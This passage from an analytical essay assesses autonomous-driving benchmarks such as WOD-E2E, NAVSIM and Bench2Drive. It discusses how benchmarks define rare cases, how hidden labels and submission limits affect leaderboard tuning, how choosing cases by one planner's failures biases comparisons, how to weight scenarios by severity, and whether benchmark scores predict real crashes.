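Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that a planner writing out its reasoning while driving scored 70.23 and took 1.7 seconds per decision, while one that trained on the reasoning labels but didn't write out its reasoning scored 70.91 and took 0.2 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds, more than the distance to the pedestrian behind the van. Written reasoning may therefore be more useful as a training label than as a step in driving. An investigator shouldn't treat it as a record of why the car acted as it did.

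### Hard cases or ordinary frequencies

A benchmark of rare cases gives each team many informative failures, but, as with any enriched test set, its score isn't a failure rate on the road. Even the rarity of the cases can be uncertain. Waymo puts the frequency of the events in WOD-E2E at under 0.003 percent of daily driving in its contest rules, but the paper's figure is 0.03 percent. The mileage in the paper supports the higher figure.

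Xu and colleagues had Gemini compare WOD-E2E with other datasets, using a prompt that defined four tiers of rarity by complexity, risk and unusual features. A high score could therefore mean that a scene is rare, dangerous or merely crowded. To find out which, the researchers could have people rate a sample without knowing which dataset each scene came from, and check whether planners fail more often on high-scoring scenes.

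KITScenes has a looser standard of rarity. Wagner and colleagues count night driving as long-tail because about 88 percent of the scenes in nuScenes, an older dataset, are from daytime. Night driving isn't rare on the road, but this is still a reasonable choice for a benchmark, given how badly some cars detect pedestrians after dark.

Systems developed on hard cases can also do worse on easy ones. Huang and colleagues trained the same planner on nuReasoning and on NAVSIM, a benchmark of mostly ordinary recorded driving. On nuReasoning, the planner trained on NAVSIM scored 52.63, and the one trained on nuReasoning without reasoning labels scored 64.98. On NAVSIM, the planner trained on nuReasoning with all its labels scored 72.73, and the one trained on NAVSIM scored 81.95. Differences between the two datasets' cameras may explain some of both gaps. Still, a developer who uses an edge-case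 benchmark needs a separate test of ordinary driving.

### Open labels or hidden ones

Outsiders can inspect and correct public labels, but teams can also tune their systems to them. For WOD-E2E, Waymo publishes the first 12 seconds of each of its 1,505 test clips, withholds the other eight seconds, and limits each team to six submissions every 30 days. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboard remains open.

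The limit slows tuning but doesn't prevent it. Suppose scores vary between clips with a standard deviation of 2, which is plausible on a scale from 4 to 10. The average over 1,505 clips then has a standard error of about 0.05, twice the gap between the top two systems in the table. A team that used every submission for a year would have about 73 tries. If its versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best score would overstate the team's real performance by about 0.12, more than the gap between first place and RAP. Versions of one system share most of their errors, so the true effect is smaller, but a difference of a few hundredths is still weak evidence that one system is better than another.

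Teams can also train directly on the scoring formula. Poutine uses the rater score as a training reward, and *GGDriver* uses it to train the planner to choose among its candidate paths. Xu and colleagues present Poutine's gains as evidence that a reward should match the final test. That is true if the score measures safety well. Where it doesn't, as with the planner that brakes 0.3 seconds late, training on it does not push a planner to improve.

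Hidden labels make such weaknesses harder to find. Sun and colleagues had to use the validation set, whose ratings are public. They plan a closed test set that changes over time, with people labelling each new submission. This would make tuning harder, but each entry would add labelling costs, and scores from different years would be difficult to compare.

### Recordings or scenes that react

In a recording, other road users always repeat what they originally did. If a planner brakes harder than the recorded car did, the driver behind can't respond. The planner also chooses a path only once, so a small error can't grow into a large one.

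The planner in *GGDriver* scored 94.2 out of 100 on recorded NAVSIM scenes, where the human drivers scored 94.8. In Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated drives where the planner's actions determined what happened next, the same design completed only 45 percent of the routes, though this was more than any other planner in the comparison.

Bench2Drive has artificial images and deliberately difficult situations, while NAVSIM has real images of mostly ordinary traffic. The gap between the scores combines those differences with the effect of reacting traffic, so the scores don't show that the planner drives nearly as well as a human on real roads or that it fails on more than half of them. Xu and colleagues chose recordings because realistic simulation of what the cameras would see takes too much computing power.

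Wagner and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of a simulator from recordings. For each scene they provide three reference paths, which can include a crash or leaving the road. A plan that resembles a crash scores 0, and one that resembles the expert's scores up to 10. They compared this score with driving scores in Bench2Drive and found a correlation of 0.59. The correlation for distance was −0.45, which is expected to be negative because a larger distance is worse.

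With a correlation of 0.59, the score accounts for about a third of the variation in the simulator's scores. All the paths in the comparison came from a single driving model, so the comparison shows which scenes that model handled badly, but doesn't test whether the score would rank different models in the same order as the simulator.

### Cases chosen because a detector failed

Building a hard test from a system's failures takes little effort, but it biases comparisons against that system. Suppose planners A and B each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 scenes, and 40 of these failures are shared. On a benchmark made of A's failures, A scores zero and B scores 60 percent, even though both planners fail equally often on the full set. The scores are reversed if the benchmark is made of B's failures.

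Combining both sets of failures is fair to A and B, which each succeed on 60 of the 160 scenes, or 37.5 percent. But it favours planners tested later. If planner C also fails on 100 of the 1,000 scenes, and shares 40 failures with A and 40 with B, including 20 common to all three, then it fails on only 60 of the 160. C scores 62.5 percent and looks better than A and B, although all three fail equally often on the full 1,000 scenes.

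These overlaps are realistic. Sun and colleagues compared the worst tenth of scenes by rater score for Poutine and for RAP. Of the scenes on either list, 25 percent were on both, the same share as for A and B. Among five planners on NAVSIM, the overlap between any two planners' failures ranged from 17 to 44 percent.

Sun and colleagues argue that a good measure should find scenes that are hard for everyone. Their own threat labels for two planners overlapped by 73 percent. But the planners added threats in 65 and 51 percent of scenes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by about 40 percent. Two random sets that each held a tenth of the scenes would overlap by about 5 percent.

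It is also doubtful that a safety benchmark should include only scenes that are hard for every system. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, reflective strips caused two cars to fail but barely affected a third. Such a benchmark would drop that case, even though the two cars would still put pedestrians at risk. It is better to choose scenes by their content, without looking at any system's results. Benchmark makers who use failures should take them from many different systems and name those systems, so that readers know which scores to discount.

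### A list of hazards or distance from the training data

Most of these benchmarks rely on a list of categories. WOD-E2E has eleven scenario types, and Sun and colleagues took their 32 threats from California's driver handbook. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) proposes replacing such lists with a definition based on the training data. It treats a new image and its correct label as an edge case if the pair's probability under the training data is close to zero.

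Their best argument is that people can't list everything and tend to list what people find difficult. They point out that one catalogue classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the most automated cars BMW and Mercedes sold used their automation only in traffic jams. For a learned model, what matters is whether the training data covered the situation. Measuring distance from that data requires no list, and the measure updates whenever the developer adds examples.

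The best argument for a catalogue is that danger and unfamiliarity are different properties. Schmidt and colleagues exclude the van scene because a pedestrian emerging from behind a car is a known risk that mainly requires careful driving, and they leave such cases to future work. A catalogue can list the scene with a severity rating and show regulators in plain words whether anyone has tested it.

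The experiments used a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather street images from Germany and nearby countries, and reduced each image to a short numerical summary. One version of the method scores a new image by its distance from the 50th most similar training image. Another fits a smooth distribution to the summaries.

Both versions rated a random image of Indian streets or real bad weather as stranger than a random Cityscapes image more than 99 percent of the time. Averaging the network's own uncertainty over the image worked much worse, and for Indian streets it usually rated the Cityscapes image as stranger.

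The cameras also differed between datasets, which may partly explain those near-perfect results. The artificial fog avoids this problem because Schmidt and colleagues used existing Cityscapes images with fog added by software. They also made a foggy version of Lost and Found.

| Density of fog | Cityscapes: foggy image rated stranger | Cityscapes: segmentation score | Lost and Found: foggy image rated stranger | Lost and Found: obstacle score |
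|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 66.6 |
| Light | 68 percent | 75.8 | 60.5 percent | 67.6 |
| Medium | 87 percent | 73.6 | 70.3 percent | 68.2 |
| Dense | 98.5 percent | 68.5 | 88.2 percent | 69.6 |

The segmentation and obstacle scores are for the stronger of two networks. On Cityscapes, that network's accuracy fell as the fog became easier to detect, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that their measure tracks how much the fog harms the network. They report correlations above 90 percent, but almost any steady trend across only three fog densities would produce correlations that high.

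The results on Lost and Found were different. As the fog thickened, the images became easier to recognise as foreign to the training data, but the same network became slightly better at finding obstacles. The weaker network's score fell from 55.8 without fog to 50.1 in dense fog. Distance from the training data therefore measures how strange an image is, but a developer still has to test whether a given network fails on it.

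Defining edge cases by their distance from the training data also ties the definition to one training set. Two companies with different data would have different edge cases, which is accurate but makes a shared benchmark impossible. A case also stops being an edge case once similar examples enter the training data, even if the model learned nothing from them. A developer can get more from combining both methods, using a catalogue to decide which dangers must be tested and distance to find unfamiliar recordings for people to inspect.

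### Adding severity and changing frequencies

The National Academies propose a kind of benchmark that none of these datasets yet provides. Its makers would divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm a failure in each could cause. The risk from each scenario is that harm multiplied by its probability. A system would pass only if its total risk stayed below a set limit across a range of scenario frequencies.

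In the following invented example, a harm of 1 is a scratched bumper.

| Scenario | Share of situations | Harm | Planner A fails | Planner B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pedestrian nearby | 98.9 percent | 1 | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Pedestrian in plain view | 1 percent | 100 | 0.5 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Pedestrian hidden by a van | 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

Planner B has the better average, with 99.5 percent of situations handled correctly compared with 99.0 percent for A. Its risk is three times as high. Per 1,000 situations, the expected harm is

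- **Planner A:** 9.9 + 5 + 20 ≈ 35
- **Planner B:** 4.9 + 5 + 100 ≈ 110

If the tolerance is 120, both planners pass. But in a district full of delivery vans, the third scenario might make up 0.5 percent of situations instead of 0.1. The expected harm then rises to 115 for A, which still passes, and to 510 for B, which fails. The range of frequencies matters because a company may test in one city and expand to another.

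The result depends on the harm assigned to each row. If hitting the hidden pedestrian counted for less than about 62 scratched bumpers, B would have the lower risk at the original frequencies. Few people would value a death that low, but weighing a broken leg against a hundred minor collisions is harder, and the National Academies don't provide a scale. They warn that a single model built to withstand every frequency may be extremely conservative and perform poorly, and they suggest looking for methods that adapt as conditions change.

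WOD-E2E takes a small step in this direction by giving its eleven scenario types equal weight in the average, so that common types don't dominate rare ones. Equal weights would also favour planner A in the example, whose average failure rate over the three rows is 1.2 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for B. But a failure on an empty street would then count as much as one behind the van.

### Whether scores predict accidents

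None of the papers on these benchmarks compares scores with accidents in real-world use. Xu and colleagues checked the rater score against a simulator, Wagner and colleagues did the same for their own score, and Sun and colleagues relied on people's judgement of threats. These checks make it more likely that a very low score indicates a bad planner, but they don't show how many crashes an extra tenth of a point would prevent.

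Test scores can, in principle, be compared with real-world outcomes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2011 that drivers of cars with its top rating for side impacts were 70 percent less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of the worst-rated cars. That study used years of data on deaths across many car models. But the planners at the top of the WOD-E2E leaderboard are mostly research systems that carry no passengers, and robotaxi companies don't publish scores for the software they use on the road.

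To test whether a benchmark predicts performance on the road, a robotaxi company could run its past software releases on the benchmark and compare each release's score with its crash record. Waymo's cars have had about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, so a release that drove 20 million miles would have about 13, with a standard error of 27 percent. The company could detect a difference between two releases only if one had roughly twice the crash rate of the other. It would therefore need many releases, or a more frequent outcome such as driving into closed lanes or passing school buses.
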